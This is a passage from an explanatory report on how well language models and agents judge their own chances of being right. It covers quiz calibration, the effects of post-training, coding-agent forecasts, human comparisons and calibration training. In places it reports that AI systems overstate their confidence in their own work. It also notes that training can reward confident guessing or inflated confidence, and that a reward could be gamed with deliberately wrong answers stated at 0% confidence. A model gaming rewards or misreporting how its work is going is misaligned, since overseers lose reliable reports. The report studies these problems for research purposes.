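A multiple-choice test only requires a model to compare the options. To test whether a model could judge a single answer, the researchers had it answer an open question, then showed it its answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they called P(True). P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Models seemed to have particular trouble judging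 their own answers, as answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong regardless of which model judged them.

The third measure, P(IK), is the model's estimate, before it proposes an answer, of the probability that it knows the answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown to the training data, then trained the model to predict the label. On new questions from the same trivia collection, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated, with an AUROC of .864. On other kinds of task, it was often poorly calibrated.

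P(IK) could just measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other model's, which suggests at least a little self-knowledge.

### What later training does

Most people never use a model that has only been pre-trained. Developers first train it further to follow instructions and give helpful replies, which is called post-training. This often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for replies that people prefer.

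OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pre-trained version of GPT-4 as highly calibrated on part of MMLU and shows that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. On average, the two versions did equally well on multiple-choice exams, so the model had not simply become worse at answering questions.

Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but that one adjustment largely fixed the problem on three tests. They raised the "temperature" to 2.5, which means dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, converting the results back to probabilities, and rescaling those to add up to 1. This turns a 90–10 split between two answers into roughly 71–29. The models had kept much of their information about which answers were more likely, but their probabilities were too extreme.

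Kalai and colleagues suggest that post-trained models guess when unsure because most benchmarks reward it. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% confident then has an expected score of −1 if it answers (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should abstain.

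This explains confident guessing better than overconfident percentages. A model could give its best guess, add that it is only 20% sure, and still get full marks whenever the guess is right. The benchmarks ignore the 20%, so they don't reward the model for inflating it. Human raters may reward it, though. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer assured replies, RLHF may teach models to state more confidence.

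Post-training methods differ in how they affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B: the pre-trained version, one trained further on example replies, and one trained after that on people's preferences between replies. The first two, both trained with cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, were better calibrated. The third, trained with a method that isn't a proper scoring rule, was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that the training objective was the cause, since the extra training on example replies did much less harm.

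Post-training does not always worsen calibration the way it did for GPT-4. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the pre-trained versions. This held for all three ways of measuring confidence and across model sizes.

The chat format also worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that six models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as though the user had written it improved calibration considerably, without retraining.

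In another repair, *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pre-trained model to correct the confidence of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 points to 7.0. The method doesn't need the right answers, so it is a partial exception to the rule that correcting a forecaster requires a record of outcomes. But it relies on the pre-trained model being well calibrated on the questions at hand, and the theoretical reason to expect that applies only to questions like those in its training data.

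### How overconfident are recent models?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, by Don Moore and colleagues, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, following an analysis plan set in advance. The models gave their favoured answers an average probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. This overconfidence of 9 points matches the typical figure from earlier studies of people.

Overconfidence varied with difficulty, as it does in people. The models were generally underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6%. They were also overconfident when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were false.

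These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. Models receive a person's sex and minimum age and guess the age at which the person died. They also estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US government life tables supply the correct probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true chance was 92.0%.

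LifeEval is especially useful for separating calibration from accuracy, because most models guessed about equally well. Even the best possible guesses would have scored only 56.8%.

| Model | Score | Stated confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 9.8 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5 |
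| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 14.2 |

Each of the first four pairs compares two models from the same developer. The developer markets the upper one as a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering, and the lower one is a chat model. The reasoning model was better calibrated in all four pairs, and the small differences in score can't explain the gap. The Llama pair contains no reasoning model, and there the larger model had the higher ECE.

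This is good evidence that some models give better probabilities than others of equal accuracy, but weaker evidence that they can recognize their own limits. A model that has learned roughly how ages at death are distributed can calculate the chance that a guess falls within ten years, and a reasoning model has more opportunity to do this calculation before answering. Michael and colleagues note that the life tables may have been in the models' training data. There is no such table for judging whether one has misread a logic puzzle, which is a different skill.

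### Are more capable models better calibrated?

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows results for the volunteer and ten of the models.

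| Test-taker | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | .103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | .103 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 7.6 | .121 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 7.8 | .141 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 | .149 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 8.3 | .133 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 | .105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | .213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 | .145 |
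| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 | .251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | .367 |

Picking answers at random and always stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of .1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, although all of them answered more than half the questions correctly.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that accuracy and calibration diverge, since the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Their full results show a fairly strong link all the same. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and ECE works out at about −.79, or −.71 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is far worse calibrated than the rest. That looks bad for McCluskey's claim that calibration is only weakly related to capability.

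However, every model took the same test, so the hard-easy effect distorts this comparison as it does with students. Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were each right about 69% of the time, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Low differed by less than half a percentage point in accuracy, but one had nearly twice the ECE of the other. The volunteer was better calibrated than any of the models, but one person's result can't establish a human average.

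Results within model families are mixed. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points while ECE fell by about 7 points, so most of the improvement in ECE must have come from better confidence estimates. From Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.6, ECE also fell by about 7 points, but accuracy rose by 11, which could explain the whole improvement. In the GPT-5 family, ECE barely changed with ability. GPT-5 High and Low are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and the difference between their ECEs is smaller than the variation from one run to the next. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, had an ECE almost as low. That figure may be too low, because Nano refused to answer 18.7% of the time and the benchmark treats each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by design.

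ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but they base this on Brier scores, which also improve when a model simply gets more answers right. The top two models show why this matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score, although Gemini was more accurate and Claude had the lower ECE.

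Studies that measure confidence by token probabilities or repeated samples don't show a consistent link between calibration and capability either. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, but that accuracy and calibration weren't noticeably correlated across the tasks in BIG Bench. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among pre-trained models that answered directly. Among overconfident post-trained models, they found little correlation beyond what follows from arithmetic, since a model that is right 90% of the time can't be more than 10 percentage points overconfident.

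The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning improves discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success averaged .94 for reasoning models and .48 for the others. But *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, describes work in which long reasoning improved performance and worsened discrimination. A long argument may raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer as much as in a right one.

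On questions that are easy to check, recent strong models are often better calibrated than weaker ones, only partly because they are more accurate. But models of equal accuracy still differ by a factor of two or more in calibration error. McCluskey's argument depends on that kind of variation among capable systems.

### Forecasts of real events

Quiz questions are an imperfect test of a model's confidence because the answers may have been in its training data. A model can't have memorized the result of a future game. Liu and colleagues report that some commercial models discriminated better than people on tasks such as predicting the results of American football games. But these experiments tended to use fewer than 50 examples, so chance could easily hide overconfidence as large as the 9 points that Michael and colleagues found.

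Sports forecasts take longer to score than quiz answers, but they are easier to test than forecasts about a war. New games are played every week, the rules stay the same, and teams don't change their tactics in response to a language model's predictions.

### What makes these questions easy to test

Quiz questions are easier still because each has one fixed answer, so a program can mark thousands of replies without anyone deciding what counts as success. There are also many similar questions, and no opponent to bluff or adapt.

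Current models only partly fit McCluskey's expectation of good calibration on easily tested predictions, since they are often several points off even on multiple-choice questions. This may be because nobody used the test results to train the models' confidence. When Kadavath and colleagues did train on such results, P(IK) became very well calibrated on the same kind of question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the models it examined had published results for dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but none for calibration, so the scores don't show whether the developers had checked calibration.

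## Can AI systems predict whether they will succeed at a task?

A language model can answer a quiz question in one reply, but fixing a bug in a large program can take dozens of steps. An agent is an AI system that works in steps, choosing actions and using software tools until it finishes. McCluskey's early system would be an agent that forecasts the results of much larger tasks.

### Forecasts before the attempt

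Barkan and colleagues gave models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model first estimated its chance of solving each task in a single attempt, replying only with a percentage. The researchers warned the model that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted each task separately, and automatic tests checked its code.

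Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. To test whether more capable models predicted better, the researchers ranked the models in each family by their average score on four tests of coding, science and general knowledge. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each higher-ranked model, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend. But the Claude models had more room to improve, since most had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

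All the models faced the same tasks, which were easier for the stronger models, so the hard-easy effect should have made those models look less overconfident. That may explain part of the fall in overconfidence in the Claude family, but it doesn't explain the rise in AUROC. It also makes it more surprising that overconfidence didn't fall in the other two families. Their stronger models solved more tasks, so their stated confidence must have risen about as much as their success rate.

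*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* reports a more favourable pattern, in which less competent models were more overconfident at coding, as were models working in rare programming languages. But the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence rises with task difficulty, could produce both results, so they are weak evidence that stronger models are better at predicting their own success.

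### Nine contracts

Experience might improve a model's predictions even where greater capability doesn't. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts for Python tasks. Each contract paid $1 if the model's code was correct and cost it $1 if not. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The whole history stayed in the conversation, and the instructions described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence.

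The researchers wanted every model to have a 50% chance of being able to do each task, so they selected 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A series of nine tasks can have 2⁹ = 512 patterns of solved and failed tasks, and each model worked through one series for every pattern. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, received a slightly altered set. This design left out 676 tasks, including all those that some models could do and others couldn't. A model could therefore predict its success well by recognizing tasks that are hard for any model, without knowing anything particular about itself.

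Accepting every contract earned nothing on average, and so did declining every one. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would have earned 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1's average estimate of its chance of success barely changed from the first contract to the ninth, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat, but its acceptance rate fell much more, reaching about half, the ideal rate, by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract.

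Eight earlier results are limited evidence, but they should have affected a model's estimates. Suppose a model expects to succeed 85% of the time, accepts the first eight contracts, and succeeds at four. That record is about 15 times as likely with a true success rate of 50% as with one of 85%. A model that took the record at face value would have lowered its estimates sharply.

The models that earned more had mostly not become better at predicting which tasks they could do, and Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve at all. A model can earn more with the same estimates by raising the confidence it requires before accepting a task. Suppose a model wins $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It gives five tasks a 95% chance of success and can do four of them, and it gives another five a 75% chance and can do one. If it accepts all ten, it wins $5 and loses $5. If it accepts only the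 tasks it rated at 95%, it wins $4 and loses $1. In both cases, its estimates for the ten tasks are on average 35 points too high.

Models received feedback only on contracts they accepted. This makes overconfidence easier to correct than underconfidence, because a model gets feedback when it accepts a contract and fails, but not when it declines one it could have completed.

### Were the decisions sensible?

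Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions fitted their stated chances of success. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a cut-off in the stated chance for each group, above which the model accepted and below which it declined. A single cut-off per group predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers concluded that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates, and that the models lost money because the estimates were too high.

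For someone who cares only about the average profit, the right cut-off in a bet of $1 against $1 is 50%. The models' cut-offs were higher, which the researchers read as aversion to risk. At the cut-off *p*, a rational agent with *w* dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where *u* is the value it places on each amount of money. Solving this for one amount after another gives each model's full scale of values. All the scales rose with money, as a rational agent's should. That wasn't much of a test, however. Rearranging the equation shows that each extra dollar is worth (1 − p)/p times the one before, which is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 100%, so the scale could hardly have come out otherwise. The evidence for rationality is mainly that the decisions followed a cut-off so consistently.

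The models' apparent aversion to risk may have another explanation. If risk aversion alone explained their choices, a steady cut-off of 80% would mean that they valued each dollar at a quarter of the one before, and the ninth at about 1/65,000 of the first, which would be odd. They could have made the same decisions if their stated percentages were inflated and their choices partly corrected for it. The instructions also told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which would raise the cut-off by itself. Either way, a model's choices can be more cautious than its forecasts, so an overconfident percentage doesn't necessarily lead to reckless action.

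### Does confidence improve during the work?

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models can better predict their success once they have started a task. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from software projects that a model has to fix. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could each issue up to 70 commands per task. After every command, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the models that the accuracy of these estimates was what counted.

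All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, on average, as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Four models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC when they assessed their finished work than after their first command.

The Sonnet models' ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail improved at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which at first widened the gap between the two. But confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, and the gap shrank. These models seem to have taken edits and test results as signs of progress, though unsuccessful work produces them too.

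Reasoning models did no better than the other models, and in some cases did worse. The researchers had expected them to do better because their training might encourage them to notice mistakes and change course. This experiment is a fairer test of reasoning models than the first two, in which the researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning. Here they could leave it on, because a model can't complete dozens of commands in hidden reasoning before giving its first estimate.

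Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence fell during a task instead of rising, but was no better at predicting success. They had one copy of a model do the work and a second copy review its progress a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while the true success rate was 27%, so it went from 31 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident. Its confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. At some point after the halfway review, its average estimate must have matched its success rate almost exactly, even though its AUROC was about 0.52, meaning its estimates distinguished successes from failures barely better than guessing.

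The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who was asked to make the prediction. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work about its own chances. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate reviewer and prompted it to look for signs of confusion, which a reviewer will usually find in unfinished work when looking for them.

### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues' main results concern estimates that models made before and after the work. They chose 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average repair changes 107 lines of code across about four files. They tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, always using copies of the same model for the estimate and the work.

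When forecasting before the work, the model could read the project's files and history but couldn't run or change anything. When estimating afterwards, it could see the proposed repair and explore the repaired program, but still couldn't run the tests. In a third version, it was instructed to look for bugs in the repair before giving an estimate.

| Model (success rate) | When it gave the estimate | Overconfidence (points) | ECE (points) | AUROC | Brier score |
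|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 35 | 35 | .62 | .33 |
| | After the work | 39 | 42 | .58 | .40 |
| | After hunting for bugs | 26 | 30 | .55 | .31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 77 | 77 | .53 | .77 |
| | After the work | 55 | 66 | .51 | .65 |
| | After hunting for bugs | 40 | 53 | .57 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 37 | 38 | .64 | .34 |
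| | After the work | 34 | 37 | .55 | .36 |
| | After hunting for bugs | 20 | 24 | .64 | .26 |

The models' estimates after attempting the tasks averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, but their actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Gemini's estimates before attempting the tasks averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ from one task to another. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, but only 11% of those for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%.

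Always predicting each model's overall success rate would have given Brier scores of .23, .17 and .20 for the three models. None of the models scored that well under any of the three instructions. Their estimates contained a little information about which tasks would succeed, but overconfidence worsened their scores more than this information improved them.

Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from faulty marking, because an automatic test sometimes rejects a repair that works. But for the average estimate Claude gave after the work to have been right, the tests would have had to wrongly reject about 34 of the 73 repairs marked as failures, or nearly half.

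Kaddour and colleagues also ran a small check, on 25 tasks, of whether the models favoured their own work. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's. But Gemini also rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets, which a preference for their own code can't explain.

### Why less information did as well

For all three models, the estimates made before the work had higher AUROCs than the ordinary estimates made afterwards, even though the later estimates drew on strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished repair anchors the reviewer. Before the work, the model has to estimate how hard the task is, whereas afterwards it tends to judge whether the code looks reasonable.

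One example concerns a dark-mode setting for a web browser. Beforehand, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the repair required the exact name of an internal setting that it could not look up. After reading the repair, the model judged the logic to be sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

The evidence for the difference is weak. Claude solved only 27 of the tasks, so its AUROC depends on how those 27 rank against 73 failures, and a few different results would change it substantially. Its 95% confidence interval runs from .49 to .78 for estimates before the work and from .42 to .67 for estimates after it. GPT's intervals overlap even more. None of the differences is statistically significant. All three are in the same direction, but if there were no real difference, that would happen by chance about one time in four,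 or more often if the results are correlated because the models attempted the same tasks. It is safer to conclude only that seeing the finished work did not visibly improve discrimination, which is still surprising.

For GPT and Claude, taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave the best discrimination in the study, with AUROCs of .68 and .65. It also gave the worst calibration, because the higher estimate was always the more optimistic one.

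### What hunting for bugs changed

Telling the model to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by 13 to 15 points but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. One failed repair was a small, plausible change to a library catalogue's search. In an ordinary review, the model estimated an 85% chance that the repair would work. When told to look for bugs, it estimated 25%, because it traced what happened to the search results and found that a later step would drop the new field.

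A lower estimate can come from real scrutiny like this or from general pessimism. To tell which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far each model's estimates fell on successful and failed repairs. GPT's fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so they were more pessimistic overall but no better at distinguishing the two. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failures suggest scrutiny, but with so few tasks, the gap between successes and failures wasn't statistically significant for either model.

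Agreement among several models was a poor sign that their prediction was right. Before starting work, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. An AI that checked its plans with other AIs could therefore get unanimous answers that were usually wrong.

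### Rescaling with known outcomes

If GPT's estimates are too high by about the same amount everywhere, someone with a record of results can simply adjust them. Kaddour and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, a standard method that passes each estimate through an S-shaped curve:

corrected estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b)),

where *s* is the model's original score and the numbers *a* and *b* are whatever makes the corrected estimates fit the known outcomes best. This cut the ECE of GPT's estimates after the work from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that it reached by hunting for bugs.

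The method doesn't improve discrimination. As long as *a* is positive, the corrected estimates rank the tasks in the same order as the original ones, so the AUROC stays at .58. Because the original estimates are only weakly related to success, most corrected estimates should end up fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%.

Even the ECE of 0.01 makes the calibration look better than it is. In 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate by about 5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually show an error larger than 0.01. The reported error was probably measured on the same 100 tasks used to correct the forecasts.

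A correction that turns 73% into 35% is also accurate only for repairs like these. If the model still predicted 73% on other tasks where it succeeded 5% of the time, the corrected figure would be 30 points too high.

### How do people compare?

None of these coding experiments included people. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both to estimate their performance before and after. One task was a game like Pictionary, in which players guess what a rough sketch depicts. The 164 human players had 15 seconds per sketch. They practised on five sketches and learned the answers, then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. After guessing those 20 without feedback, they estimated their score. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played the game 30 times.

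| Player | Forecast before | Actual score out of 20 | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | .79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | .76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | .74 |

ChatGPT played as well as people did, and its average forecast before the game was as accurate as theirs. After playing, people's estimates were slightly more accurate, while ChatGPT's were much less accurate. Gemini recognized less than one sketch in 20 and had presumably done badly when practicing too, but after the game it estimated that it had recognized about 14. Its AUROC was still similar to the others', because it tended to give higher confidence to the few sketches it got right. That figure is rough, since it depends on about 28 correct guesses.

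Cash and colleagues suggest that people learned from how hard the game felt. A player who remembers having no idea what a scribble was lowers their estimate. A chatbot has a record of its guesses but presumably no memory of struggling with them. Its guesses may look equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, much like the tidy repairs that misled the reviewers in the coding study.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, says that only people could adjust their expectations afterwards. The study's other experiments are less favorable to people. In one, participants answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether the true number was above or below a given figure. People got 11.5 right on average, which is about chance. They had forecast 11.2, and afterwards they lowered their estimate to 9.7, which is worse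 than chance. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 13.2 and lowered its estimate from 14.8 to 13.7. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident throughout, but its estimate also moved in the right direction. Sonnet's AUROC was .65, while people's was .50, the level expected by chance.

The last experiment used 30 either-or questions about an unnamed university, based on data that was not on the internet. Claude Sonnet 3.7 forecast 18.9 correct answers and scored 19.3. ChatGPT-4o forecast 22.7, scored 16.3, and afterwards estimated that it had scored 22.9. Sonnet was therefore nearly perfectly calibrated in advance on questions it couldn't have memorized, while ChatGPT-4o, from the same period, overestimated its score by more than six answers. This again supports McCluskey's expectation that AI systems will vary widely in how well they judge themselves, but it is evidence against any general rule that they are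 worse at this than people.

The chatbots in that study date from 2023 to early 2025, and the newest models in the coding studies date from around the end of 2025. Much more capable models have appeared since, and these gaps may have narrowed, but the results within model families don't justify assuming that they have.

### Testable is not the same as tested

Most of the models were overconfident, some by 40 points or more. McCluskey would expect good calibration on these tasks, because success at them is easy to test by his standard. All of them had a clear right answer. Programs marked the code, and the two people marking each guess in the drawing game agreed 99.6% of the time.

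As with quiz questions, the reason may be that nobody scored the models' forecasts in training. Developers routinely reward models for writing code that passes its tests, but the models don't have to predict whether it will pass. Oppenheimer, one of the researchers on the chatbot study, suggests in Bittel's article that a chatbot might judge itself better after thousands or millions of trials. Developers can run that many trials on coding tasks, and some researchers have begun training agents to predict their own failures.

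The need for a score also limits what we can learn from such experiments about novel interactions. None of the tasks involved an opponent, and all of them had scores, so the results can't show whether missing feedback makes overconfidence worse. The models were most overconfident where they failed most, which could be the hard-easy effect alone. Separating that effect from the effect of missing feedback would require comparing two kinds of task on which a model succeeds equally often, one where its forecasts have been scored before and one where they haven't.

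## Does an AI system's calibration on one kind of task carry over to another?

McCluskey's claim depends on calibration being fairly specific to the tasks on which a system learned it. The most direct test is to make a system well calibrated on one set of tasks, then measure its calibration on a different set without further feedback. Calibration might be worse on the second set just because those tasks are harder, so a fair test also needs either similar success rates on both sets or a comparison with a similar system that didn't get the calibration training.

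Earlier results gave researchers reason to expect worse calibration on the second set. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that models that sort images or text into categories become less well calibrated as the inputs shift away from the training data. P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model knows an answer, was also often poorly calibrated outside trivia. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued that language models need extra training to be reliably calibrated at all. More recently, researchers have given models that training and tested whether it improves calibration on other kinds of tasks.

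### Training a model to state its true chance

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it can serve as a training signal. If the true chance of success is q and the model states p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest when p equals q. The trainer never needs to know q, only how each attempt turned out.

A model trained on this score alone could cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a right answer. The expected reward becomes

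q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)².

An honest model loses nothing to the second term and has an expected reward of q², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic penalty used in pre-training, a model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it tried to answer correctly and reported its confidence honestly, but 0 if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported 0% confidence.

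### From one set of questions to another

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. It had to answer, analyse its uncertainty in writing, and state how confident it was. They then tested it on six other question collections covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and science.

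The table compares this model with the original and with one the researchers trained in the usual way, by rewarding only right answers. A fourth version used a second model, trained on graded HotpotQA answers, to supply the confidence.

| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 53 | .54 | 53.3% | 40 | .54 |
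| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | .50 | 53.9% | 46 | .50 |
| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 7 | .66 | 53.9% | 24 | .58 |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | .69 | 56.2% | 21 | .68 |

The model trained for calibration had an ECE of 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 on questions from six other datasets. Average difficulty can't easily explain the gap, because the model was right nearly as often on the other questions, and before this training it had been better calibrated on them than on HotpotQA. But the six datasets range from school arithmetic to obscure facts, so some of the 21 points may come from the model failing to adjust its confidence on datasets much easier or harder than HotpotQA.

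The model trained with the calibration reward was about as accurate as the one given ordinary training, but its ECE was 34 points lower on HotpotQA and 25 points lower on the new questions, so most of the reward's benefit carried over. Ordinary training left the model worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than it was before training, which is a bad sign for an early system whose developers reward it only for succeeding.

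Some of the benefit may have come from general caution. Two thirds of the training questions lacked evidence, and a model that had only learned to state lower numbers would look less overconfident on every task. But lowering every number by the same amount can't raise AUROC, which rose from .54 to .68 on the new questions, almost as high as on HotpotQA. The model could still distinguish likely successes from likely failures on the new questions, but its percentages no longer matched its success rates. Its confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same new question also added up to more than 100%, so it was still overconfident.

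Discrimination carried over less well when Damani and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems instead. Its AUROC fell from .67 on mathematics to .60 on other subjects, and its ECE rose from 10 points to 25. They first trained another version on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty. Its ECE on the other subjects was only 18 points, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

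Training for calibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) more than analysing uncertainty before answering did. The ordinarily trained HotpotQA model's ECE on new questions fell from 46 points to 39 when it analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model trained for calibration had an ECE of 26 without this analysis.

### Narrow and broad training

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained models to state their confidence on academic questions, school mathematics, trivia, or all three together. They also tested the models trained on all three with questions about common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table averages their results on one of their two measures of discrimination.

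| Training | Test | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject | The same subject | .62 | .74 |
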